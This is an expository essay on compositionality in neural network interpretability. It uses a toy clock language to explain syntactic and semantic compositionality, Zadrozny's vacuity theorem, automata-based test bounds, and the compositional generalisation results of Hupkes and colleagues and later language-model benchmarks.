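# Syntactic and Semantic Compositionality in Neural Network Interpretability

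## Parts, rules and meanings: the background

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, but training sets the numbers inside it, and those numbers come with no labels. Researchers can study a network's behaviour by feeding in inputs and recording outputs, or they can study the computation in between. An important question is whether a network can be explained from its behaviour alone.

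A process is compositional when its result depends only on some basic parts and how they are joined. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, distinguished two kinds of compositionality in models. A model is syntactically compositional if an analyst can write it out as explicit parts joined by known rules. With semantic compositionality, the analyst relies only on the fact that some such breakdown exists. Duneau built on *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), in which Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) drew a wide range of AI models, from decision trees to transformers, as diagrams of connected parts. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, then applied the framework to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into components that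 people can understand.

A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most affected a classifier's output, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them, which is a good reason to look inside the classifier itself. Tull and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical, so the same map would "explain" either answer.

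Gauderis and colleagues observe, however, that someone can know every low-level component of a network and still find its behaviour opaque. Layers and neurons are just the parts that the architecture supplies. Engineers can often flatten a computation from many layers into few, or spread it over more, so nothing guarantees that a layer boundary falls anywhere meaningful. Researchers therefore have to choose the parts themselves. An explicit breakdown may be very hard to find, which raises the question of how much they can do without one.

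### The principle of compositionality

The underlying idea comes from the philosophy of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), an entry last revised in 2025, gives the traditional statement: an expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, adds that philosophers always read the principle with a silent "that's all" clause, so that nothing besides those two things may make a difference. Most formal languages satisfy it. Whether natural languages do is contested. Defenders point out that people understand sentences they have never met before, and that someone who understands a few expressions can usually understand the recombinations too. Opponents point to context. "I conquered Gaul" is true when Caesar utters it and false when Cicero does, although the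 words and their order are the same. (A common repair is to apply the principle separately within each context.)

Writers often credit the principle of compositionality to the German logician Gottlob Frege. His formal language, the Begriffsschrift, does work along these lines. A name refers to an object, "conquered" refers to a function from two objects to a truth value, and "Caesar conquered Gaul" refers to whatever that function returns for Caesar and Gaul. It is less clear whether Frege held the general principle. Tull and colleagues warn that many such attributions are wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records scholarly dissent over whether he extended it from reference to sense, the thought that a sentence expresses. Richard Montague's 1970 work belongs to the tradition that made compositional theories a dominant approach to natural-language meaning.

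The principle has a strict form, local compositionality, and a looser one, global compositionality. Under local compositionality, the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its immediate constituents and the last rule used to combine them. So if "biblioklepts" means exactly what "book thieves" means, "biblioklepts steal" and "book thieves steal" must mean the same. Under global compositionality, the meaning can also depend on how "book thieves" was constructed, so the two sentences could differ in meaning. The mathematics that Duneau and the others use enforces the local form.

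### A clock hand and three words

A very small language is enough to show how this mathematics works. Take a clock face with one hand and four positions: 0 at the top, 1 at the right, 2 at the bottom and 3 at the left. The hand starts at 0. A sentence is a string of words, and there are three words to choose from:

- "step" adds 1 to the position;
- "jump" adds 2;
- "mirror" sends position *p* to −*p*.

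All arithmetic is modulo 4, so positions wrap round and 4 becomes 0. "Mirror" therefore swaps left and right and leaves top and bottom alone. The answer to a sentence is the hand's final position. "Step jump mirror" takes the hand from 0 to 1, then to 3, then back to 1. Word order matters, because "step mirror" ends at 3 and "mirror step" ends at 1.

### String diagrams

A string diagram is a drawing of boxes joined by wires. Each wire stands for a type of data, and each box stands for a process that turns the data on its input wires into the data on its output wires. Behind the drawings lies category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, which makes them exact enough to calculate with. (Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, treat the subject at length, including the use of string diagrams as syntax.)

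The clock needs only one type of wire, "position", and four boxes. The box "start" has no input wire and one output wire. The boxes "step", "jump" and "mirror" have one of each. The sentence "step mirror" becomes:

```
[start]──position──[step]──position──[mirror]──position──
```

This is joining in sequence: the output wire of one box becomes the input wire of the next, which is legal only if the types match. Boxes can also be joined in parallel, side by side on separate wires. With two clocks, A and B, one could draw:

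```
hand A  ──[step]────[jump]──
hand B  ──[mirror]──[step]──
```

If hand A starts at 0 and hand B at 1, then A ends at 3 and B ends at 0. One can work this out row by row, one clock at a time, or column by column, moving both hands together. Both calculations give the same answer and have the same drawing. In ordinary algebra one has to write down and apply a law to equate them, but in a string diagram their equality is built into the notation, as is the freedom to slide boxes along their wires. A bare wire also counts as a process, the one that leaves its data unchanged.

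A diagram specifies how the parts connect but not what they do. For example, the diagram of "step mirror" doesn't show that "mirror" sends 1 to 3.

### From sentences to answers

Two maps connect a sentence to an answer through its diagram. The syntax map, *e*, sends each sentence to the diagram that shows how it is built. For the clock, *e* places "start" and then adds one box per word, from left to right. English is harder because *e* must return one diagram per sentence, and a phrase like "big dogs and cats" has two structures, depending on whether the cats are big. Duneau typically requires all valid derivations of a text to be formally equivalent.

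The diagrams come from a syntax, which is a finite set of parts and the rules for joining them. It matters that the set of parts is finite, because the set of sentences may well be infinite. For example, three words are enough to make clock sentences of every length.

The component map, written *g*, supplies the content. It gives the wire the set of positions {0, 1, 2, 3}, gives "start" the value 0, and gives each remaining box a function:

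$$g(\text{step})(p) = p+1, \qquad g(\text{jump})(p) = p+2, \qquad g(\text{mirror})(p) = -p \pmod 4.$$

*g* must be a functor, which means it preserves the way boxes are joined. It maps two boxes in sequence to the function of the first followed by the function of the second. It maps boxes in parallel to their functions applied side by side, and a bare wire to the function that changes nothing. The values of the wire and the four boxes therefore determine all of *g*.

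That includes diagrams that are not sentences. Removing "start" from the diagram of "jump mirror" leaves a fragment with a loose wire at each end. The fragment has no final position because it has no starting position, but *g* must still assign it a function, *p* ↦ −(*p* + 2), which equals 2 − *p* modulo 4. Duneau stresses that an explicit *g* therefore provides values for far more than whole sentences.

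The functor condition also requires local compositionality. "Step step" and "jump" have the same function, *p* ↦ *p* + 2, so exchanging one for the other never changes an answer, whatever words surround them. If "step mirror" always sent the hand to 0, while "step" and "mirror" behaved as usual everywhere else, the pair would work like an idiom. No functor could give the pair that function while keeping the usual functions for the two words.

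A model of the clock is anything that takes sentences to answers. There are now two routes from a sentence to an answer:

```
sentences ─────── model ───────▶ answers
    │                               ▲
    └── e ──▶ string diagrams ── g ─┘
```

The drawing commutes when both routes give the same answer for every sentence. Duneau writes this as model = *e*; *g*, where the semicolon means "and then". (Strictly speaking *e* is a functor as well. But in Duneau's set-up each sentence is an isolated item that joins to no other, so the demand to respect joins puts all its weight on *g*.)

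### Three models of the clock

Model P stores three maps, one per word, each with four entries. It starts at 0 and applies the maps in the order of the words. P is built exactly as the drawing shows, with *e* followed by *g*.

Model Q is a table with one row for every sentence of one to six words, or 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 rows. Each row holds the correct answer. Q contains no position that changes from word to word and no entry for what "mirror" does to a hand at 1.

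Model R composes three small maps as P does, but its map for "mirror" leaves every position unchanged. For "jump mirror", R gives 2, which is correct because 2 is its own mirror image. For "step mirror", it gives 1 instead of 3.

P and Q agree on all 1,092 sentences, so the diagram commutes for those sentences with either one on the upper route. With R there, it doesn't commute under the *g* given above. It does commute under a different component map that sends "mirror" to the function that changes nothing, so a model can compose its parts flawlessly and still be wrong.

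### What the word "compositional" can apply to

Duneau treats compositionality as a property of a process relative to a chosen set of rules, and lists three things that may be compositional: the meaning of a language, the internal structure of a model, and the function a model implements.

The clock language is compositional by design. Duneau thinks English most likely isn't fully compositional, because of idioms, composite nouns and meanings that shift with context, though legal documents and logic puzzles may come close. Duneau therefore works with a restricted fragment of English, and similarly assumes that the correct answers to the task's questions follow from the parts of the text and how they connect. Duneau doesn't separate syntactic from semantic compositionality for a language or a task, because neither involves a particular implementation.

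This separation matters for models. P and R have compositional internal structure, and Q has none. But P and Q compute the same function, as far as the table shows, so if that function is compositional when P computes it, it is also compositional when Q does. Tull and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a model's "compositional behaviour", which researchers study through its performance on suitable tasks, and its "modularity", which concerns its architecture or implementation.

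R shows why finding compositionality in both a language and a model isn't enough. R uses the same diagrams as the clock language but assigns the wrong value to one box. Other models might follow a quite different set of rules. Duneau's practical aim is a model and a task that are compositional relative to the same syntax, but the values of the parts also have to be right.

### Two words with shifting senses

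"Semantic" is the more confusing of the two. In Duneau's phrase "semantic compositionality", it concerns the function that a whole model computes. Tull and colleagues, followed by Gauderis and colleagues, use "semantics" for the concrete content of the wires and boxes, so the semantics of "mirror" would be the function *p* ↦ −*p*. Their map from diagrams to content, the "representation functor", plays the same role as *g*. Duneau's phrase is meant for cases in which the functions of the boxes may be unknown, so taking it to describe a model whose boxes have known functions would nearly reverse its meaning. The two senses are closer when one applies the representation functor to a whole diagram instead of a single box, because the result is then the function of the entire model. Gauderis and colleagues also use "semantics" in this sense, for the input-output behaviour that an explanation must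 preserve.

Papers also use "interpretation" in different senses. For Duneau it can be any assignment of values to sentences, so Q's table would qualify. For Tull and colleagues it is a partial map from a model's components to "human-friendly" terms. For example, someone might label a wire "brightness" and read its value 0 as "dark" and 1 as "bright". The label matters because 0.5 means different things on a brightness wire and a size wire. On the clock, reading position 3 as "the hand points left" is an interpretation in Tull and colleagues' sense, but giving "mirror" the function *p* ↦ −*p* is not.

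The last column fixes one usage for everything that follows.

| Term | Duneau | Tull and colleagues, Gauderis and colleagues | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| semantic, semantics | in "semantic compositionality": concerns the function a whole model computes | the concrete functions of the boxes, and by extension of the whole diagram | only in the phrase "semantic compositionality", in Duneau's sense |
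| what *g* gives a box | its value or meaning | its semantics or representation | its value, or its function |
| interpretation | any assignment of values to sentences | human-readable meanings for components | human-readable meanings only |
| syntax | often the map *e* itself | the diagram and its stock of parts | the parts and joining rules; *e* is the syntax map |

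## Semantic compositionality: what behaviour alone can establish

A model can behave compositionally even if nobody has written down its parts. Duneau covers this case in Definition 19. A model is semantically compositional with respect to a syntax map *e* when there exists a component map *g*, possibly one that nobody has specified, such that

$$\text{model} = e\,;\,g.$$

Syntactic compositionality uses the same equation, but there the analyst must specify *g* explicitly.

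Clock models P and Q satisfy Definition 19 equally well on the 1,092 sentences in Q's table, because they give the same answers there and the definition doesn't depend on how a model computes them. R satisfies it too, with a *g* in which "mirror" has no effect.

Behaviour can also show that no suitable *g* exists. Suppose we change one row of Q so that "step mirror" gives 0 instead of 3. The sentence "mirror" also gives 0. If the wire carries only a position, and the answer is that position, then both sentences leave the same thing on the wire, so adding "step" to each must give the same answer. But "step mirror step" still gives 0, and "mirror step" still gives 1. These four rows prove that the altered Q isn't compositional in this sense, and the proof requires no knowledge of how Q works.

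### Working out a part's function from the answers

To find out what a fragment contributes, one can swap it for another and see whether any answer changes. Call two fragments *u* and *v* equivalent when

$$\text{answer}(x\,u\,y) = \text{answer}(x\,v\,y)$$

for all strings of words *x* and *y*, including empty ones. This definition doesn't mention *g*. (Duneau instead defines synonyms as fragments with the same value under *g*, which is usable only once someone has *g* in hand.)

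The clock has infinitely many fragments, but they fall into just eight classes:

| Function | Some fragments in the class | Effect on the hand |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | bare wire, "jump jump", "mirror mirror" | none |
| *p* + 1 | "step" | quarter turn |
| *p* + 2 | "jump", "step step" | half turn |
| *p* + 3 | "step jump", "jump step" | three-quarter turn |
| −*p* | "mirror" | swaps 1 and 3 |
| −*p* + 1 | "mirror step" | swaps 0 with 1, and 2 with 3 |
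| −*p* + 2 | "mirror jump", "jump mirror" | swaps 0 and 2 |
| −*p* + 3 | "step mirror" | swaps 0 with 3, and 1 with 2 |

These are the eight symmetries of a square whose corners are the four positions. Of the 256 functions from four positions to four positions, only these eight can occur, because each clock word is a rotation or a reflection, and any combination of rotations and reflections is also one or the other. An observer who knows this can identify the class of any fragment from the answers to the fragment alone and to "step" followed by the fragment. For "mirror" those answers are 0 and 3, and no other row of the table has that pair.

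One can recover the positions in much the same way. Two sentence beginnings belong to the same group if every continuation gives the same answer for both. "Step step step" and "jump step" are then in the same group, and there are four groups, one for each position of the hand. Adding "mirror" to any beginning in the group for position 1 gives a beginning in the group for position 3. So someone with access to all the answers could construct a complete *g* without examining the model's internals.

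Logicians have proved a general version of this. Suppose that every fragment of a language occurs in at least one sentence, and let each fragment's value be its equivalence class. Then the classes of the parts and the rule that joins them determine the class of the whole, because replacing the parts one at a time with equivalent ones never changes any answer. A sentence's class also determines its answer, so the meanings of whole sentences can always be extended to their parts.

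This result holds for any assignment of answers to sentences, including a random one. That is a problem for Definition 19, because if suitable values for the parts always exist, their existence can't be evidence of anything.

### When the claim is empty

The proof against the altered Q assumed that the wire carries only what the model reports at the end, but it usually carries more. Suppose the clock's task is to answer the question "Is the hand at the top?" The answer is no after "step" and no after "jump", but if we add another "jump" to each, the answer stays no in the first case and becomes yes in the second. A correct model therefore has to keep track of the hand's position and convert it into yes or no at the end. The syntax needs one more box for this, "read", which ends every sentence and turns the contents of the wire into an answer.

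If there are no limits on what the wire may carry, it can carry a list of words. "Start" supplies the empty list, each word has the function "append this word", and "read" looks up the answer for the finished list. This *g* is a valid functor. It gives the fragment "jump mirror" the function "append 'jump', then append 'mirror'", as joining the two boxes requires. The same construction works for any function from sentences to answers, so the altered Q now qualifies, as does a model that answers at random.

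Duneau argues that *g* can't be an arbitrary dictionary of sentences, because it must also give consistent values to every fragment. The list construction meets that demand and puts the dictionary in the last box. Duneau acknowledges that a claim of compositionality can be vacuous for other reasons, for instance because *g* maps everything to the same value or because the syntax has no interesting structure.

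The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* records the view of some philosophers that compositionality places no substantive restriction on theories of meaning. In 1994 Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, gave this view a theorem. Let *m* assign any meanings at all to a set of expressions that one can join in pairs. Then there is another assignment, μ, such that for all expressions *s* and *t*

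$$\mu(s.t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu(s)(s) = m(s).$$

The equation on the left makes μ compositional, since the value of a whole is the value of one part applied to the value of the other. The equation on the right lets anyone recover the original meaning. Zadrozny's construction turns μ(*s*) into a table. One row pairs *s* with *m*(*s*), and for every possible continuation *t* another row pairs μ(*t*) with μ(*s.t*). The tables are defined circularly in terms of one another, so Zadrozny works in a version of set theory that guarantees exactly one solution to such systems of equations. Requiring meanings to be computable doesn't rule out this construction, because μ is computable whenever *m* and the set of expressions are.

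Kazmi and Pelletier, and separately Westerståhl, criticised the argument in 1998, and Lappin and Zadrozny replied to both in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. One natural objection concerns synonymy. The table for *s* contains a row for *s* itself, so two expressions with the same original meaning receive different tables. Likewise, on the clock, "step step" and "jump" append different lists even though they are interchangeable in every sentence. A critic could reasonably say that such a μ encodes the meanings without being a theory of them.

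A synonymy requirement restores the content only if it is strong enough. If sentences with the same answer must have the same value, the altered Q fails again, because this is the assumption that refuted it. If only interchangeable fragments must have the same value, every model still passes, because the equivalence classes meet that condition automatically. The stronger version is too strict for the yes-or-no clock, where a correct model must distinguish positions that give the same answer. Lappin and Zadrozny conclude that a systematic theory of meaning need not be compositional.

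### Limits that give it content

The most direct remedy is to limit the functions that *g* may use. Zadrozny illustrates this with two grammars for decimal numerals. One adds each new digit on the right, so the new value is 10 times the old value plus the digit. The other adds it on the left, and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values then gives the new value. For example, "5" and "05" both stand for five, but putting a 7 in front gives 75 and 705. If each numeral also carries its length, the left-hand grammar becomes compositional again, much as the yes-or-no clock does once its wire carries a position.

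Like model R, the left-hand grammar can also be compositional and wrong: one polynomial semantics for it reads every number backwards.

The syntax must also be limited, because any model would be compositional if each sentence had its own box. Duneau's requirement of a finite stock of parts rules this out for the full clock language, which is infinite, but not for the 1,092 sentences in Q's table. For that table, the claim is informative only if the parts recur in many sentences.

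A third kind of limit is on size. Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, proposes defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle. This fits the clock well. A correct model needs four values on its wire. A model that answers every sentence correctly except "step mirror" needs seven, because the start, the point after an opening "step" and the point after "step mirror" each need their own value. If the answers were random, almost every sentence beginning would need its own value, and the number would grow without limit. A suitable *g* exists in all three cases, but the smallest one varies greatly in size.

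The claim that some *g* exists becomes very strong once the wire and "read" are limited. If the wire is kept at four positions and the answer is the position, there are 4 choices for "start" and 4 for each of the 12 entries in the three word functions, which makes 4¹³, or about 67 million, component maps. There are 4¹⁰⁹², or roughly 10⁶⁵⁷, ways to fill in Q's table. The claim therefore rules out nearly every possible table, whereas it would rule out none without a limit on the wire or on "read".

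### From a training set to the whole language

Semantic compositionality is appealing in practice because a few correct answers might guarantee all the others. Duneau sets this up with two more definitions. Definition 23 defines the compositional closure Σ* of a set of sentences Σ as all the sentences that can be built from the parts in the diagrams of Σ. For example, the closure of "step mirror" contains every string of "step" and "mirror", however long. Adding "jump" to Σ extends the closure to the entire clock language.

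By Definition 22, a model compositionally generalises over Σ and a syntax when the task is semantically compositional relative to that syntax and, if the model agrees with the task on Σ, it also agrees on Σ*. A model that gets a sentence in Σ wrong meets the second condition trivially, so the property is interesting only for models that have learned their training set.

Duneau then argues that one can sometimes prove generalisation without testing it. Step by step, the argument is:

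1. The correct answers are semantically compositional relative to a syntax map *e*.
2. The model is semantically compositional relative to the same *e*.
3. The model gives the correct answer to every sentence in the training set Σ.
4. The closure of Σ is the whole language.
5. So the model gives the correct answer to every sentence in the language.

According to Duneau, once the model and the task share a syntax, only step 3 remains to be established. Duneau includes this step because two models can share rules without assigning the same values to the parts.

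But R is a counterexample, although Duneau doesn't discuss a case like it. Let Σ contain all the clock sentences in which no "step" or "jump" comes before a "mirror". Σ includes "step", "mirror jump" and "mirror step step", but not "step mirror". The clock's answers and R's are both compositional relative to *e*. In every sentence of Σ, "mirror" acts on a hand that is still at 0, where reflecting has the same result as doing nothing, so R answers all of Σ correctly. Every word occurs in Σ, so its closure is the whole language. Steps 1 to 4 hold, yet R answers 1 instead of 3 to "step mirror".

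The argument needs the further premise that the training set determines how each part acts. It isn't enough for the set to contain each part. Specifically, any two permitted component maps that agree on Σ must also agree on Σ*. R's training set doesn't meet this condition. Of the 256 functions on four positions, 64 send 0 to 0, and no sentence in Σ distinguishes them as candidates for "mirror". Even if only the eight symmetries are permitted, two candidates remain, the correct reflection and R's function.

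With this premise, the argument is valid, and the size of the training set it requires depends on which functions *g* may use. Suppose the wire carries one of the four positions, the hand starts at 0, and the answer is the final position.

- If each word must be one of the eight symmetries, six sentences are enough: each word alone, and each word after "step". Those two answers give the word's effect at 0 and at 1, which identifies the symmetry.
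- If each word may be any function on four positions, twelve sentences are enough. "Step", "jump" and "step jump" bring the hand to 1, 2 and 3, so one can try all three words at each of the four positions.
- If the wire may carry anything and "read" may do anything, no finite training set is enough.

Zadrozny similarly restricts the combining function for numerals. If it must be a polynomial of degree 1, then three values of the meaning function uniquely determine the semantics of the right-hand grammar. In each case the result depends heavily on the assumption about *g*, which Σ can't supply. R's perfect score on its training set doesn't reveal that anything is wrong.

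### How long the test sentences must be

Duneau notes that establishing the equality of two functions is hard in general, but automata theory gives an exact bound for finite machines. An automaton here is a device with a finite number of internal states that reads a string one symbol at a time, updates its state at each symbol, and outputs yes or no depending on its final state. The clock that shows only whether its hand is at the top is an automaton with four states and three symbols.

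If two such machines with *m* and *n* states ever give different answers, they do so on some string of at most *m* + *n* − 2 symbols. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues note in *Remarks on Separating Words* (2011) that this bound is the best possible. The more obvious method of running the machines side by side and tracking pairs of states gives a weaker bound of *mn* − 1.

The better bound comes from sorting states into groups, and *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) contains a similar proof. We first pool the states of both machines and divide them by their immediate answers, which gives two groups. We then separate any states that a one-symbol continuation can distinguish, then those that need two symbols, and so on. If some round separates nothing, no later round will either, because a longer continuation is one symbol followed by a shorter continuation.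 So every useful round adds at least one group. There can't be more groups than states, so there are at most *m* + *n* − 2 useful rounds after the initial division.

For two machines with four states each, the bound is 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. Q's table contains exactly the sentences of one to six words. If a yes-or-no model of the clock has at most four states and gives the right answer for the unmoved hand, then agreement on all the sentences in the table guarantees agreement on sentences of any length.

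The guarantee depends on knowing the number of states. A version of Q extended to answer 0 to every sentence of more than six words still passes every test in the table, but answers 0 instead of 3 when "step" occurs seven times in a row. Vaandrager gives the general argument in *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness*. Any finite set of tests has a longest member, and one can always build a machine that behaves correctly up to that length and incorrectly beyond it. So no finite set of tests can establish that an arbitrary machine is correct.

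Such a set does exist if the number of states is limited. Vaandrager describes a classic method, due independently to Vasilevskii and Chow, for testing a machine with at most *k* more states than the specification. The tester finds a string that leads to each state of the specification, follows each of these strings with every string of up to *k* + 1 further symbols, and then adds strings that reveal which state the machine has reached. For *k* = 0 this checks every transition. The answer from the clock that reports its position already reveals the state, and the method yields the same twelve sentences as before, along with a few shorter or duplicate ones.

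However, each extra state the tester allows for makes the longest tests one word longer, which triples the number of those tests in the clock example. Allowing for ten extra states produces about 800,000 different sentences.

These results don't carry over to models with real numbers on their wires, because a single real number can encode an entire sentence. For example, a model can assign the digits 1, 2 and 3 to "step", "jump" and "mirror", start with a hidden value of 0, and have each word with digit *d* change the hidden value *x* to (*x* + *d*)/10. After "step" the hidden value is 0.1, and after "step jump" it is 0.21. Every sentence produces a different number, whose decimal digits represent the words in reverse order. An unrestricted "read" box can then give each sentence any answer. This is the "append this word" construction on one wire with simple arithmetic, and no finite set of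 tests can exclude it.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states after all. But a single 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values. If a model used all of them as states, the *m* + *n* − 2 bound would require sentences of up to about 4.3 billion words. Any useful guarantee for such a model has to come from a restriction on the functions it can compute, as in the example where six sentences were enough to identify three symmetries.

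## Testing for compositional behaviour from outside

A single wrong answer shows that a model doesn't follow the rules of its task, so the practical problem is to choose sentences likely to produce one. Passing a finite set of tests can't prove that an unrestricted model follows the rules. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) collects five ideas about compositionality from linguistics and philosophy and turns each into a behavioural test. Duneau restated all five using syntax maps and component maps. The faulty clock models show how most of the tests work.

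### The five tests

Systematicity is the ability to use known parts in new pairings. Model R failed at this when it got "step mirror" wrong after training on data that never put "step" or "jump" before "mirror". Duneau builds the test set by swapping fragments of the training diagrams for others with the same wire types at each end. Duneau follows Hadley (1994) in separating a weak form of systematicity, in which a part appears only in positions where it appeared in training, from a strong form, in which it can appear anywhere its type allows.

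Productivity is the ability to handle longer inputs. The extended version of Q fails to do this at seven words. Duneau's test set is the compositional closure of the training set, cut off at a maximum number of rule applications. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) objects that nobody can demonstrate generalisation over an unbounded domain, and concludes that productivity isn't falsifiable. The premise is right, and it means productivity can't be confirmed, but the conclusion seems too strong because one wrong answer to a long sentence refutes a claim of productivity.

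Substitutivity means that replacing a fragment with a synonym, one that has the same value, shouldn't change the answer. "Step mirror" and "mirror step step step" are synonyms because they have the same function on the clock. The altered Q gives 0 for the first and 3 for the second, so Q fails this test.

A test for overgeneralisation checks whether a model applies a rule even where its training data contradicts it. The tester falsifies a few training answers, for instance by recording 0 instead of 3 for "step mirror", and checks whether the model still gives 3. If it does, it is overgeneralising, much as children do when they say "goed" instead of "went". Duneau falsifies answers at random and marks the model against the true ones. The model overgeneralises if it does at least as well on the falsified sentences as on the others. A strong tendency to overgeneralise is a sign of compositional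 learning, but it is not always desirable, because real languages contain exceptions.

The localism test checks whether a model is locally compositional, meaning that a part's value doesn't depend on its surroundings. For example, 14 − (2 + 3) should give the same result as 14 − 5. Hupkes and colleagues ask the model for the value of the innermost part, replace that part with the model's own answer, and repeat this outwards until the whole expression has been evaluated. They then check whether the result matches the model's answer when it is given the whole expression at once.

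All five tests require a syntax for the task to identify which pairings are new. The systematicity and productivity tests need only the syntax and the correct answers. The overgeneralisation test also needs control over the training data, which outsiders don't have for a commercial language model. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* therefore uses 45 handcrafted English examples built around existing exceptions, which are expressions whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts. The substitutivity test needs the task's component map, or at least a list of synonyms derived from it.

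Of the five properties, only localism may require the tester to look inside the model. Under Duneau's definition, a model is local only if it is syntactically compositional, since otherwise its fragments have no values to compare. Hupkes and colleagues' version needs only the model's outputs, but it works only where those outputs are also valid inputs. To apply it to the clock language, the tester would first have to add a word for "start at position 3".

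### The factor and the score

Duneau condenses each comparison into two numbers. Let acc_A be the model's accuracy on a base set A, and acc_B its accuracy on the set B that tests generalisation. For a yes-or-no task,

$$\text{factor} = \max(0,\ \text{acc}_A - \text{acc}_B), \qquad \text{score} = (1 - 2\cdot\text{factor})\cdot\text{acc}_A.$$

The factor is the drop in accuracy from A to B, and the score is the accuracy on A multiplied by 1 minus twice the factor. If a model gets 0.95 on A and 0.75 on B, the factor is 0.20 and the score is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If a model is perfect on A but guesses on B, and guessing succeeds half the time, the factor is 0.5 and the score is 0. Doubling the factor is appropriate only for tasks with that rate of success from guessing. For overgeneralisation, A contains the untouched training sentences and B contains the falsified ones.

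A model that guesses at random gets 0.5 on both sets. Its factor is 0, the best possible value, and its score is 0.5. The model with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75 scores only 0.07 higher, although it is far more accurate on both sets. A model with 0.60 on both sets scores 0.60, which is higher than either. If the most accurate model got 0.55 on B instead of 0.75, its score would fall to 0.19, well below the random model's, even though it would still be more accurate on both sets. The score therefore means little without the two accuracies.

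### What good overall accuracy hid

Hupkes and colleagues tried their tests on an artificial translation task called PCFG SET. Each input is a chain of instructions for editing strings of symbols, and the correct output is the edited string. For example, "repeat A B C" gives "A B C A B C". Instructions can be nested, so "echo remove_first D K , E F" first discards "D K" and then repeats the last remaining symbol, giving "E F F". The task uses ten editing functions and 520 symbols. The researchers generated about 100,000 examples and matched their lengths and depths of nesting to those of English sentences. To discourage memorising, they never used the same string of symbols twice as a starting argument.

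They trained three kinds of network that were popular at the time. A recurrent network reads its input one word at a time, a convolutional network combines neighbouring words in small windows, and a transformer can relate any two positions directly. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
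| Systematicity | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, both synonyms equally common | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, one synonym only in very short inputs | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation, at its peak | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The substitutivity and localism rows show how often two outputs of the same model agreed, whether or not they were correct. The last row shows the largest share of exceptions to which a model applied the rule at any point in training.

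The transformer's accuracy was 0.92 on a task designed to require compositional solutions. When the researchers kept four pairs of functions out of the training data, its accuracy on inputs containing those pairs was 0.72, and for the pair "swap repeat" it was 0.53. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned some common pairs, such as "repeat copy", as single units, which would not hurt accuracy as long as every pair occurred in training. Such a network might still be compositional relative to a larger set of parts, so the test rules out only compositionality relative to the ten functions.

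Even this test was fairly undemanding. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that most operations had probably appeared in training in most of the positions where the PCFG SET tests put them, so the tests required something close to Hadley's weak systematicity.

To test productivity, Hupkes and colleagues trained networks on inputs with up to eight functions and tested them on inputs with nine or more. Long inputs are harder even for a network trained on them, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show a failure to generalise. The researchers therefore also compared networks trained with and without long examples on inputs of the same length. Those trained without long examples were less accurate at almost every length.

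The high substitutivity scores partly overstate how far the models treat synonyms as equivalent. A model's outputs can match because it treats two words as synonyms or because it has learned each word separately and answers correctly both times. Errors distinguish these possibilities, because a model that treats two words as the same should make the same mistakes with both. In the harder version of the test, the transformer's outputs matched 90% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time in cases that contained an error. In those cases, the recurrent network's outputs matched 14% of the time and the convolutional network's 9%.

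In the localism test, a network might handle "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although the second is the first with its inner step already done. The starting strings in the training data had at most five symbols, and most of the mistakes the researchers examined involved longer strings. When they applied each function to increasingly long strings, the recurrent network's accuracy fell to zero at six symbols and the transformer's fell to zero above nine. The networks may have learned something like "reverse up to five symbols" instead of "reverse".

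Overgeneralisation depended heavily on how rare the exceptions were. The figures in the table come from training data in which exceptions made up 0.1% of the occurrences of the rarer function in each pair. At 0.5% the networks hardly overgeneralised, and at 0.01% the recurrent network and the transformer never learned the exceptions. Hupkes and colleagues didn't tune the networks, and they warn against reading the results as general claims about the three architectures.

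### Language models on controlled tests

Early results for large language models were also poor. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Dziri and colleagues that transformers reproduce memorised pieces of a computation and fail catastrophically at unfamiliar depths. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, varied the names, numbers and clauses in 100 school mathematics problems. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

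Newer models are much less affected by changes of wording. *Measuring Stability* used the same 100 problems, and only the small GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the text contained irrelevant material. Changes of format and paraphrases had little effect on the stronger models, among them o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the original drops may also have been errors of measurement. GSM-Symbolic reported that the open model Gemma-7B fell from 50.0% on the base problems to 25.6% on the variants, but when *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test, the model went from 48.0% to 47.7%. The original figures include the same 25.6% for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7B, so the large drop may come from comparing two different models. Other drops appeared in both studies. Phi-2, for example, lost 12 points in the original and 20 in the repetition.

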